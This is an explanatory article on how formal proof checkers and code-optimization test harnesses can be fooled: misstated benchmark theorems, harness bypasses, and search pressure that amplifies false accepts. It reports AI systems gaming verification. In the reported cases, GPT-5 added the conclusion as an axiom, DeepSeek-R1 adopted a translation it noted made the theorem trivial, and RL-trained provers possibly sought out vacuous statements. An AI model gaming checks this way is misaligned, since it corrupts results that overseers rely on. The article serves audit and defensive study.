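# Verifier exploitation in formal proving and automated code optimization

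## What a checker certifies and where it can be fooled

A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a candidate answer without asking a person to judge it. AI researchers widely use two kinds. Proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, are software for stating theorems and checking their proofs. Test harnesses run a candidate program, compare its output with that of a trusted program and, where speed is the goal, time it. Both have a reputation for exactness because fixed rules produce the verdict. Both also take little enough computation to run on very many answers, so developers use them to pick one good answer out of many attempts and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent.

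Formal proving and automated code optimization each use a specification, a checker and a harness. The specification is the precise statement of what an answer must satisfy, such as a formal theorem statement or a reference program. The checker decides whether an answer meets the specification. The harness is the surrounding code that runs the answers, supplies inputs, measures time and reports scores.

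### How a proof assistant accepts a proof

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, use a theorem about as short as a theorem can be. Written out in full, it reads:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two propositions, p and q, and a hypothesis, labeled h, that both hold. The claim, that q and p both hold, comes after the last colon. The rest is the proof, and `by` means that tactics will build it. A tactic is a small program that constructs all or part of a proof. One of the simplest, `exact`, supplies the object that follows it as the proof, here the right half of h paired with the left half. Other tactics search through hundreds of known lemmas for one that fits.

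Tactics produce a proof term, an object in Lean's core language with every step explicit. Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as a value of that type, so it checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type. If a proof of "q and p" left the two halves in their original order, the term would have the type "p and q", and Lean would reject it. The proof kernel, roughly 8,000 lines of C++, does this final check and nothing else. The Lean Language Reference points out that a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system. A person, a tactic or a language model may find the proof by any method, however unreliable.

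An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof, and Lean has three standard ones. The first lets logically equivalent propositions count as equal, the second does the same for objects that a mathematician has chosen to identify, and the third picks an element out of any nonempty collection. Users can declare more axioms, including the goal itself, which they can then "prove" by citing it. The placeholder `sorry`, which lets an author write a statement and postpone its proof, works in a similar way because Lean records the gap as an axiom. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, the editor's double blue check mark, its sign of a finished theorem, appears even when the theorem rests on a lemma whose own proof is `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes the gap by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through its lemmas.

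An acceptance therefore depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the acceptance to be reliable. For Lean, this includes the proof kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system and the processor. Users can enlarge the trusted base without much thought. For example, the tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code and trusting the result. Freer and Subramanian put the speedup at up to 10,000-fold, but using the tactic adds Lean's whole compiler to the trusted base.

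A partial remedy is an independent proof kernel, a second implementation of the check written by different people. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, listed 36 entries in languages from Rust to COBOL. Lean's official proof kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test suite, while several other entries accepted at least one. The official kernel's result is reassuring about faults people already know how to test for, but it is little evidence about other faults.

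The view that a proof is only as good as its statement and its checker is decades old. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separated two questions about such a proof. The first is whether the proof files really contain a derivation in the stated logic. A machine can check this, provided the reader trusts the machine, so Pollack proposed rechecking the derivation with a separate program that confirms each step, does no proof search, and is short enough to read and understand. The second is whether the formula means what its author claims. A person has to judge this, because the intended meaning is informal, and doing so requires reading the assumptions, the statement and every definition on which the statement depends, but not the lemmas. Pollack was replying to DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who had argued in 1979 that machine-checked proofs could never gain credibility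 gradually, as ordinary theorems do. Pollack argued that independent checking lets them gain it that way, but conceded that nobody can come to believe in a compiler or a processor by reading it, and that trust at that level rests on long use and on physics.

This division has needed little revision. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, divides the work the same way for AI-written proofs, with the verifier checking the answer and the human checking the question. But the human's check can also fail. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, recounts how Wiedijk showed in 2012 that the proof assistants of the day could, to some extent, display formulas misleadingly, so that even a careful reader might misread the statement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that a shortcut in a definition doesn't appear in the list of axioms, because it changes the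 statement and leaves the proof valid.

Pollack's reader is checking the work of a colleague who may have made a mistake, but the author of a proof may now be a language model. The Lean manual now distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Freer and Subramanian explain that a language model will find workarounds that get its code accepted even if it has no aim to deceive. For such cases the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports the proof term, replays it through the proof kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that the theorem matches the trusted statement. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator can now also run an independent proof kernel, nanoda. The manual lists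 what must still be trusted, and the last item is that the person stated the theorem correctly.

### How a test harness accepts a program

A GPU kernel is a program that runs one operation on a graphics processor, and faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write GPU kernels for 250 tasks. One task is to multiply a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. The kernel's outputs must match those of a trusted program, the reference implementation, which for this task is a single line using the PyTorch library. A candidate kernel might assign each of the 65,536 entries in the result to its own thread, which adds up 131,072 products.

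In code optimization, the specification is itself a program, and the candidate should agree with it on every input. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do so, so the harness tests a sample of inputs. KernelBench ran both programs on five sets of randomly filled matrices and compared the results. To check whether five was enough, Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated GPU kernels on 100 random inputs each. Fifty passed on every input, and the other fifty failed on every input because they did not compile, crashed or gave wrong output. This supports using five tests to catch accidental errors, but it is weaker evidence about programs selected for passing the tests. Inputs of one shape from one random generator also cannot expose an error that appears only on different data. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports that Ouyang and colleagues have since released a version that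 draws inputs from several distributions.

The comparison cannot require identical output. Computers round real numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so a correct GPU kernel that sums its products in a different order will differ from the reference in the last digits. The checker therefore accepts any output within a tolerance, though no value for the tolerance is obviously right. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes a system that writes GPU kernels, tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 to better match production requirements. A loose tolerance can make the check useless for some operations. For example, if every correct output lies between 0 and 0.005, a program that returns only zeros passes at a tolerance of 0.01.

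To time each program, KernelBench ran it three times to warm up the processor, then took the mean of 100 timed runs. It divided the reference's time by the candidate's to get the speedup. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate 1, the speedup is twofold. Proof checking gives only a pass or fail, but a speedup has no obvious upper limit, so a large measurement error looks the same as a large improvement.

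Tests are a weaker check than formal proof, even apart from the timer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, contrasts unit tests, which treat code as a black box, with the more comprehensive check that a proof gets. A proof about a program covers all the inputs in its statement, rather than only the ones somebody tried.

### Specification, checker and harness as points of failure

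A false accept is a wrong or empty answer that passes verification, and it can enter through any of the three parts.

The specification can be wrong. For example, someone formalizing the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd might write "less than 2" by mistake. There are no primes less than 2, so the proof takes one line and the proof kernel correctly accepts it. This is a misformalization, a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the informal problem. It is also a vacuous statement, one whose hypotheses contradict each other, so that anything follows from them. Subtler cases come from library conventions. Freer and Subramanian cite a lemma in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, that gives the derivative of a power of x with no conditions. It holds everywhere because Mathlib defines a derivative to be zero where none exists, which a reader who knows only ordinary calculus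 would not guess.

A soundness bug in a proof kernel lets it accept a proof of a false statement. For example, a hypothetical kernel that mishandles large numbers might compute 2 to the power 64 as 0 and accept a proof that the two are equal. In ordinary logic, every statement can be proved from a contradiction, so this one error would let the kernel accept a proof of anything. Faults in a test harness don't spread this way, and a tolerance that is too loose for one operation may be harmless for the next.

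The harness can fail even when the specification and checker are both sound. For example, a script might count a proof as accepted unless the word "error" appears in the output, so a run that crashes silently before the check scores as a success. *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) demonstrated a real bypass of this kind. A few lines of code wrote a fake proof of "False" directly into the table where Lean stores its results. Lean treated everything in the table as already checked by the proof kernel, so later proofs could cite the fake entry, and `#print axioms` reported nothing unusual. Mario Carneiro, replying in the thread, did not count this as a soundness bug, because the logic was intact and the check had never run. Within a day, another participant had a prototype that rechecked every stored result with the kernel, and it caught the fake. In code optimization, a harness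 fault caused the false speedups that Sakana AI's CUDA-writing agent scored in 2025.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the proof kernel as one step in a longer pipeline, with no guarantee for the translation before it or the scoring after it. It is useful to know which part failed, because repairing one does not repair another. All 36 entries in the Lean Kernel Arena could agree on a theorem about primes less than 2, and the theorem would still be worthless because there are no such primes.

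### Why search pressure matters

Faults like these can sit in a verifier for years without doing harm, because people who write proofs by hand are unlikely to stumble on them. They are more likely to be found as search pressure increases, that is, as a system tries more candidate answers against the verifier and rewards passing more strongly.

Some arithmetic makes the point. Suppose a fraction $p$ of candidates are true solutions, all of which pass, and a fraction $f$ are false accepts. Then the false share of the accepted answers is

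$$\frac{f}{p+f},$$

and the chance of at least one false accept in $N$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

Suppose a problem is so hard that only one candidate in 10 million is a true solution, and the verifier is so good that only one candidate in a million is a false accept. In a million tries, the chance of at least one false accept is about 63%. About 91% of the answers that pass are false.

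Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a system which submits one accepted answer at random submits a correct one. In the present notation it is

$$\frac{p}{p+f}\left(1-(1-p-f)^N\right).$$

With the numbers above, the success rate is about 6%. In a further 61% of cases the system submits a wrong answer, and in the remaining third nothing passes. Increasing the number of tries $N$ can raise the success rate to at most about 9%, the limit set by the first factor.

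The false share depends on $f$ relative to $p$, so a false-accept rate that sounds tiny may be far too high for a hard problem. If the same verifier checked an easy problem that one candidate in ten solves, only about one accepted answer in 100,000 would be false. To bring the false share below 1% on the hard problem, the false-accept rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a billion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to reach the same conclusion, that an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong when true solutions are rarer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the effect in experiments with imperfect verifiers. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false accepts were more likely on the hard ones that remained. When the penalty for a false accept was four times the benefit of a correct answer, the best number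 of attempts was five or fewer for all four models.

The formulas treat tries as independent draws at a fixed rate, which is too simple. A proof kernel always returns the same verdict on the same term, so $f$ measures how often the search finds a particular flaw, and it is zero if no flaw is within reach. The flaws also cluster. If one problem in a hundred has a vacuous statement, nearly every competent attempt at that problem may be a false accept while the other ninety-nine problems produce none, so an average rate describes neither the flawed problem nor the rest.

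A more serious problem is that a search can learn from false accepts. Many systems keep an archive of accepted answers and build new candidates from it. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of AI-driven discovery, shows how a false accept in such an archive shifts later candidates toward the same error, which the system then regenerates and reinforces. Reinforcement learning shifts the model itself in the same way. A trick that passes the checker earns the same reward as a real solution, and if it works on many problems it earns that reward far more often, so training makes it more frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of training doubles $f$ from its starting value of one in a million. After ten rounds, $f$ is about one in a thousand, and a million tries yield about a thousand false accepts instead of one.

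Repetition also makes an exploit easier to notice, because a thousand proofs that use the same trick stand out more than a single odd one. If they all rely on the same flaw, one repair stops them all.

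## Misstated theorems in prover benchmarks

A prover benchmark is a list of formal theorem statements without proofs. A prover, usually a language model trained to write formal proofs, attempts each statement, and its score is the share of statements for which the proof kernel accepts a proof. Developers of Lean provers often report scores on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. Three more sets appeared in 2025: FormalMATH (5,560 problems), CombiBench (100 combinatorics problems) and ProverBench (325 problems). DeepSeek published ProverBench with its prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

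People who misstate a theorem tend to notice when they try to prove it, because the proof is too easy or they can't find one. Benchmark writers mostly don't try to prove the theorems they formalize, so a misstatement can remain until someone runs a prover on it.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote automatic checkers for such faults and ran them on all five benchmarks. Other groups have ported, corrected and repackaged the originals, so the audit covers 13 released versions with 10,318 statements in all. It produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which have a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample.

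Most of the findings are warnings about arithmetic. For a division a/b, for example, a checker tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that b is not zero, using three ordinary tactics, and reports the division if they fail. A hypothesis that b is positive prevents the warning, but the tactics can miss a positivity condition contained in the definition of b's type. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labeled 55 such warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 of them real.

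Other checkers look for fatal faults. One searches small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, for a counterexample. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, which would make the statement vacuous. A third looks for declared axioms.

| Benchmark | Statements | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| FormalMATH, Lite subset | 425 | 213 | 6 |
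| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions together | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

These counts cannot be read as error rates, because the audit counts every fork separately and a single statement can trigger several checkers. Two of the miniF2F versions contain the same statements, split differently, so their 74 findings appear twice.

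More than half of the certified findings come from ProverBench, and 199 of its 208 are declared axioms. Lean users noticed the practice within a day of the benchmark's release, in a forum thread started by Rute (*ProverBench*, 2025). One exercise supposes that T is a linear function with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5 and asks for a proof that T(x, y) = 3x − 5y. The Lean file declares the two conditions as axioms about an arbitrary T, which makes them apply to every linear function. Applying them to the function that sends everything to zero gives 0 = 3. Eric Wieser derived this contradiction in the thread in one line.

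Thomas Zhu, another participant, pointed out that some other ProverBench axioms carry the result of part (a) of a problem over to part (b). Such axioms may well be true, so the certified total probably includes some statements that are neither vacuous nor false.

### Kinds of misstatement

If a formalization drops part of the conclusion, the theorem gets easier. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality occurs. A widely used miniF2F version keeps the inequality but omits the equality case. A ProofNet exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The formal version allows p to be any number. Choosing p = 1 works because the subgroup is then trivial, and the trivial subgroup is always normal.

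If a formalization omits a hypothesis, the resulting theorem is stronger than the original and may be false. One olympiad problem in CombiBench is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in the plane is colored red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first formal version was false because it did not require the points to be distinct, and if all 997 coincide, there is only one red point.

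Ammanamanchi and colleagues class dropped hypotheses and dropped conclusions as specification errors and say that these errors typically make a problem easier. That is right for a dropped conclusion but not for a dropped hypothesis. One of their own examples shows how hard such omissions are to judge. A ProofNet exercise about linear maps omits the textbook's condition that the space V is finite-dimensional. They write that the theorem needs this condition, but it is true without it, because the proof needs only a complement to a subspace, and the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts, supplies one in any vector space.

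A formalization can also omit a condition from a hypothesis. A FormalMATH problem supposes that, for every positive integer n, the sum of $a_d$ over all divisors d of n is $2^n$. The formal hypothesis also covers n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum at n = 0 is 0, but the hypothesis requires it to be $2^0 = 1$. No sequence satisfies this, so the statement is vacuous.

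Some errors come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Another FormalMATH problem is to prove that the set M of numbers $a^2+1$ is contained in the set N of numbers $b^2-4b+5$, where a and b are positive integers. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, because setting b = a + 2 turns the second formula into the first. In Lean's natural numbers, $b^2-4b$ is 0 for every b from 1 to 4, so the smallest member of N is 5. M contains 2, so the formal statement is false.

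Division by zero gives zero in Lean, and unguarded divisions make up the largest class of findings in the audit, with 1,518. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that

$$\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j b_j\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} j\,a_j^2\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{b_j^2}{j}\Big).$$

The formal version numbers the terms from 0 to n − 1. With a single term and $a_0=b_0=1$, the left side is 1. On the right, the first factor is 0 × 1 and the second is 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0.

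If the English problem is wrong, a faithful translation will be wrong too. One ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of $x^2+y^2-1=4xy$ as $x+u\sqrt3=(2+\sqrt3)^n$, where $u=y-2x$. This formula fails for the solution $x=0$, $y=1$, where $u=1$ and the left side is $\sqrt3$, which is not a power of $2+\sqrt3$. The source had swapped $x$ and $u$. The Lean version also omits the definition of $u$.

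### A vacuous statement in CombiBench

A problem from the 2011 IMO shortlist concerns an infinite periodic word W in the letters a and b whose minimal period is greater than $2^n$, where n is a positive integer. A finite word U is called "ubiquitous" if aU, bU, Ua and Ub all appear in W. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words.

To state that N is the minimal period, an early CombiBench version used two hypotheses. The first says that W has period N. The second is meant to say that no smaller number is a period:

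```
∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N'
```

The contradiction takes four steps.

1. Since n is at least 1, $2^n$ is at least 2, so N is at least 3.
2. Lean's natural numbers begin at 0, and 0 is less than N. The second hypothesis therefore covers N' = 0 and says that W does not have period 0.
3. Having period N' means that $W(z+N')=W(z)$ at every position z. For N' = 0 this reads $W(z)=W(z)$, which holds for every word.
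4. So W both has and does not have period 0, and from a contradiction Lean allows any conclusion, including that there are n ubiquitous words.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-written proof that follows this route in about ten lines and never uses the definition of a ubiquitous word. The same lines would prove that W has no ubiquitous words. The proof kernel correctly accepts them because the statement is vacuous. Writing 0 < N' < N fixes the statement. The CombiBench team has since corrected the problem. Trying to find one word that satisfies the hypotheses would have exposed the error at once, and it takes much less work than proving the theorem.

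### How defects move scores

A vacuous or weakened statement raises a prover's score, and a false one lowers it. To measure the second effect, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certifiably unprovable statements from four benchmarks, corrected them by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. As expected from unprovable statements, neither prover solved any of the originals. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. This suggests that most of the problems were beyond these provers anyway, and that the provers lost credit on fewer problems than the number of broken statements.

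Repairing weakened statements has the opposite effect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that pass rates fell when they replaced ProofNet's weakened statements with those of ProofNet#. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the benchmark is sound.

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, measured both effects on one benchmark. They compared the English and formal statements of all 488 miniF2F problems, found discrepancies in more than half, and corrected over 300 formal statements. Sixteen had been unprovable, 13 of them in the 244-problem test half. After repair, the strongest prover they tried, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved eight of those 13. They described another 45 test problems as excessively simplified. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 42 of these before repair and 36 after, while an older DeepSeek prover fell from 21 to 10.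 Goedel-Prover-V2's score on the whole test half fell from 82.0% to 74.2%.

Those scores start from the benchmark's own formal statements. Ospanov and colleagues also tested a full pipeline that starts from the English problem, as a contestant would. A translation model called an autoformalizer gets up to 128 attempts to turn the problem into a Lean statement, and a prover then gets 32 attempts to prove it. Human experts compare the theorem with the original problem and give no credit if the theorem oversimplifies it. The result therefore measures translation and proof together.

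With the same autoformalizer, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B rose from 40.2% on the original miniF2F to 60.2% on the corrected set, miniF2F-v2, and Goedel-Prover-V2 rose from 49.2% to 69.7%, a gain of about 20 points each. The headline rise from 40% to 70% is larger because it compares the first prover's original score with the second's corrected score. Part of the 20-point gain comes from easier questions. In the version behind these figures, Ospanov and colleagues added the answer to the English problem statement wherever the formal statement already contained it. In a second version, they kept the competition wording and left the solver to find the answer, and Goedel-Prover-V2 reached 61.5%.

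On the original set, the human check lowered the score of the pipeline with Goedel-Prover-V2 from 77.5% to 49.2%, because more than a third of the proofs that Lean accepted proved something much simpler than the problem. On the corrected set, the check lowered the score by fewer than five percentage points.

The unprovable statements also limit how high an honest score can be. If 13 of 244 test problems have no proof, the limit is 94.7%, and a higher score on the unrepaired set would be evidence of a false accept. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and others, reports that provers now routinely exceed 99% on miniF2F. Such scores are possible on a repaired version, and several exist. Google DeepMind evaluates its prover AlphaProof on its own repaired version, which removes all known false statements and strengthens many others to match the English, according to *MiniF2F*,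 the version's page in Lean's package index. Papers often do not say which version they used, and scores on different versions are not comparable.

### Detecting misformalizations

Static checkers need little compute and give the same result every time, but they miss most errors of meaning. In one audit, they certified five faults in the original ProofNet. *Ground False*, an audit that combined provability checks in Lean, a language-model judge and human review, found 104 of 367 ProofNet statements false and another 100 unfaithful in other ways, or 56% in all. The same procedure gave rates from 4.8% to 60% on six other benchmarks. The two audits may have used different ports of ProofNet, but that is very unlikely to explain the difference between five and 104. Static checkers do not read the English statement, so they cannot detect errors like the one *ReForm* (2025) describes in another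 ProofNet entry, where the square root of 11 became 11 and a degree of at most 80 became a degree below 80.

A language model can compare a formal statement with the English problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models 92 problems with known labels and asked about six kinds of error separately. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, flagged about nine in ten of the real errors (recall 0.91), but only about one in four of its flags was correct (precision 0.24). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had slightly higher precision (0.30) and slightly lower recall (0.87). Both were best at noticing missing conditions and wrong definitions. Claude did worst at judging whether a complete-looking translation kept its meaning, and GPT-5.2 did worst at noticing faults in the English problem itself. The problems came from sources with known errors, so precision would probably be lower on a cleaner benchmark.

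Low precision is tolerable in a first screen because false alarms only take up reviewers' time. Letting a model approve statements without human review is riskier. Ospanov and colleagues tested an automatic judge that translates the Lean statement back into English and uses a model to check whether the result agrees with the original English. With one attempt per problem, the judge accepted translations by the autoformalizer Herald for 49.6% of the original miniF2F test problems, while human experts accepted 55.3%. With 128 attempts, the judge's figure rose to 97.5%, while the figure from the experts, who looked only at the first translation that compiled, rose to 62.7%. Some of this gap comes from the experts' narrower sample, but a fallible judge should also accept more wrong translations when it is given more attempts.

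Human review also has a poor record. When *CombiBench* (Liu, 2025) was announced on the Lean forum, a reader looked at three problems and found obvious mistakes in two. Zhengying Liu, a member of the team, replied that at least two reviewers had checked every problem. Joseph Myers, who has helped run the IMO, then found three problems that used the wrong notion of distance. Mathlib defines the distance between two pairs of real numbers as the larger of the two coordinate differences, so (0, 0) and (1, 2) are 2 apart, not √5. One of the three problems, from the 2018 IMO, forbids certain stones on a grid from being exactly √5 apart. Under Mathlib's definition, distances between grid points are whole numbers, so the formalized rule doesn't exclude any placement of the stones.

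Even the expert labels used to test model judges contain errors. *Fyan* (2026), which presents a system for formalizing whole documents, compared its own judge with a simpler one on 300 pairs of English and Lean statements from miniF2F and ProofNet. The two judges disagreed on 67 pairs. By the original expert labels, the simpler judge was right on 45 of these and Fyan's on 22. After the labels were rechecked, the simpler judge was right on 24 and Fyan's on 43. The recheck therefore changed at least 21 of the 67 labels and reversed the ranking.

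Newer models seem to find errors that careful experts miss. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 recent research papers, and reviewed each one. They then ran three rounds of audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, prompting the models to test special cases and look for an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. In seven more cases the published theorem itself lacked a condition, usually a trivial one. For example, an upper bound in one paper contains the logarithm of a quantity that can equal 1, which makes the bound zero and the theorem false in that case. Browning and colleagues checked the models' reports themselves and fixed the errors before release. By October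 2026 other groups had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements, and no further misformalization had been found.

Provers can also help find misstated theorems. *Formal Conjectures* describes a public collection of 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research problems, which AlphaProof regularly attempts to both prove and disprove. When people inspect its successes, they mainly find misformalizations. A quick proof of a famous open problem is suspicious, and so is a disproof of an easy special case. The collection therefore includes over 2,000 small test statements meant only to reveal bad definitions. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations by the project's own count, while Browning and colleagues count 511 merged fixes by October 2026.

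This kind of audit can also put bounds on a score. *Formal Conjectures* compares provers on a fixed set of 100 problems, and a check after release found 14 unfaithful statements. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without getting easier, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. No prover can score above 96% on that set with valid proofs, and the known weakened statements can inflate a score by at most three points.

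*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) presents a tool that audits published proofs, checking separately whether a proof is valid and whether its formal statement matches the English problem. The tool rechecked all 635 miniF2F proofs released for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. None used `sorry` or relied on an unexpected axiom. Eleven of Kimina's 197 proofs used `native_decide`, so their validity also depends on Lean's compiler being correct. When the tool compared the formal statements with the English, using a general-purpose model of sentence similarity, it scored 15.2% of DeepSeek's test items as misaligned. Its overall rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate that *ReForm*'s expert annotators found, but two methods can agree on a rate while flagging different problems. The tool also found that the files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs contained only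 the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of every proof.

Benchmark writers can prevent some faults. By default, Lean turns an undeclared symbol into a new variable without warning. One ProverBench problem defines z as $x^m+y^n$ inside a hypothesis, but that definition does not extend to the conclusion. Lean therefore treats the z in the conclusion as an arbitrary integer, which makes the claim that a certain number never divides z false. The file would not compile with that default switched off. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching it off, banning axioms from problem files, recording the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, and replacing `sorry` with the keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without letting later code cite it.

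### Stumbling on a defect and seeking one

How much a leftover defect matters depends on whether a prover finds it by accident or learns to look for it. Ordinary proof search can find a contradiction by accident, because simplifying the hypotheses is a sensible first step on any problem. A prover trained on flawed statements might learn to test for contradictory hypotheses before it attempts the mathematics, since the test sometimes earns a full reward with little work.

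Rute's thread contains a possible example of the second kind. In one miniF2F problem, the hypothesis is that the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, equals 1/5. The Lean version writes the fourth root as 11 to the power 1/4, with 1 and 4 as natural numbers. Natural-number division rounds down, so the exponent is 0, the root is 1, and the hypothesis becomes 1 = 1/5. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 derived the contradiction and proved the theorem from it, while Kimina-Prover did not solve the problem. Zhu suggested that DeepSeek's model may have learned to recognize and exploit such errors during reinforcement learning.

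That is a reasonable guess, but one problem cannot settle it. A single call to a standard simplification tactic exposes this contradiction, so a prover that had not learned to look for defects could also find it, and its proof would look the same. Ammanamanchi and colleagues make the stronger claim that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Their audit documents the loopholes and some exploits, but it does not compare a prover before and after training. If training had taught a prover to seek defects, the prover would try to derive contradictions more often after training, even on sound statements, where the attempt is a waste of effort.

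*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports a controlled test of a related behavior, in which the model itself writes the formal statement and can introduce the defect. The researchers asked two general-purpose models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to translate 303 English logic puzzles into Lean and solve them. They found no systematic gaming when a model wrote the translation and the proof together. Even when told to prove a particular answer and given a hint that a literal translation might not suffice, the models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

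When Kim and colleagues fixed the translation first and asked for the proof in a second step, GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 cases over three runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they analyzed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. These additions tended to follow failed attempts at an honest proof, so they seem to have been a last resort. Comparing the two steps easily reveals them. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first step in a way that made the proof possible. In one case, its reasoning included the observation that a certain reading would make the theorem trivial, and it then adopted that reading. Comparing the two steps cannot reveal such an error, because the mistranslated premise is the same in both.

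How many vacuous statements a benchmark can tolerate depends on how often provers exploit them. If 1% of the statements are vacuous and a prover finds the contradiction in a tenth of those, they add about 0.1 percentage points to its score. A prover that always checks for contradictions gains the full percentage point.

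## Erdős problem 124 and proofs of the wrong statement

Misstated problems distort benchmark scores, and they can also lead people to announce mistakenly that AI has solved a problem that had been open for decades. The best-documented cases come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected more than 1,100 of Paul Erdős's problems since 2023. Erdős stated some of them unclearly, and Quanta Magazine (2026) credits Bloom with working out the most sensible version of each.

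In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs, overnight on several of the open Erdős problems. By morning it had proved the formal statement of problem 124, as Alexeev recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems* (2025). It soon turned out that Erdős had posed the problem in two versions and Aristotle had proved the easier one.

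### The two versions of problem 124

The problem starts from a finite set of whole numbers $d_1<\dots<d_r$, called bases. Each is at least 3, and together they satisfy

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ge 1.$$

The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li studied such sums in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996). In their version, the powers of each base $d$ start at $d^k$ for some fixed $k\ge1$, and the bases have no common factor. In two collections that appeared in 1997, Erdős restated the problem without those conditions, so the powers start at $d^0=1$. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, which documents the formal statements, now lists the two versions separately.

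The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet the condition exactly, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In the 1997 version, the available powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on, with one 1 from each base, so 5 can be written as 4 + 1. In the 1996 version with $k=1$, the three 1s are missing, and no sum gives 5 or 6. The question concerns only large integers, so a few small exceptions are allowed, but proving that the exceptions eventually stop is much harder without the 1s.

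With the 1s included, a known result, Brown's criterion, settles the question. If the powers are listed in increasing order and each is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it, then every positive integer is a sum of some of them. This works because if the earlier powers can make every number up to their sum $S$, and the next power $x$ is at most $S+1$, then adding $x$ extends the range to $S+x$ without a gap.

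To check the condition, let $x$ be the next power in the list, and let $d^m$ be the first power of base $d$ that is not yet in $S$. Base $d$ has so far contributed

$$1+d+\dots+d^{m-1}=\frac{d^m-1}{d-1}\ge\frac{x-1}{d-1},$$

because $d^m$ is at least $x$. Adding up the contributions of all the bases gives

$$S\ge(x-1)\left(\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\right)\ge x-1,$$

so $x\le S+1$, as Brown's criterion requires. This proves the 1997 version for every positive integer, however small.

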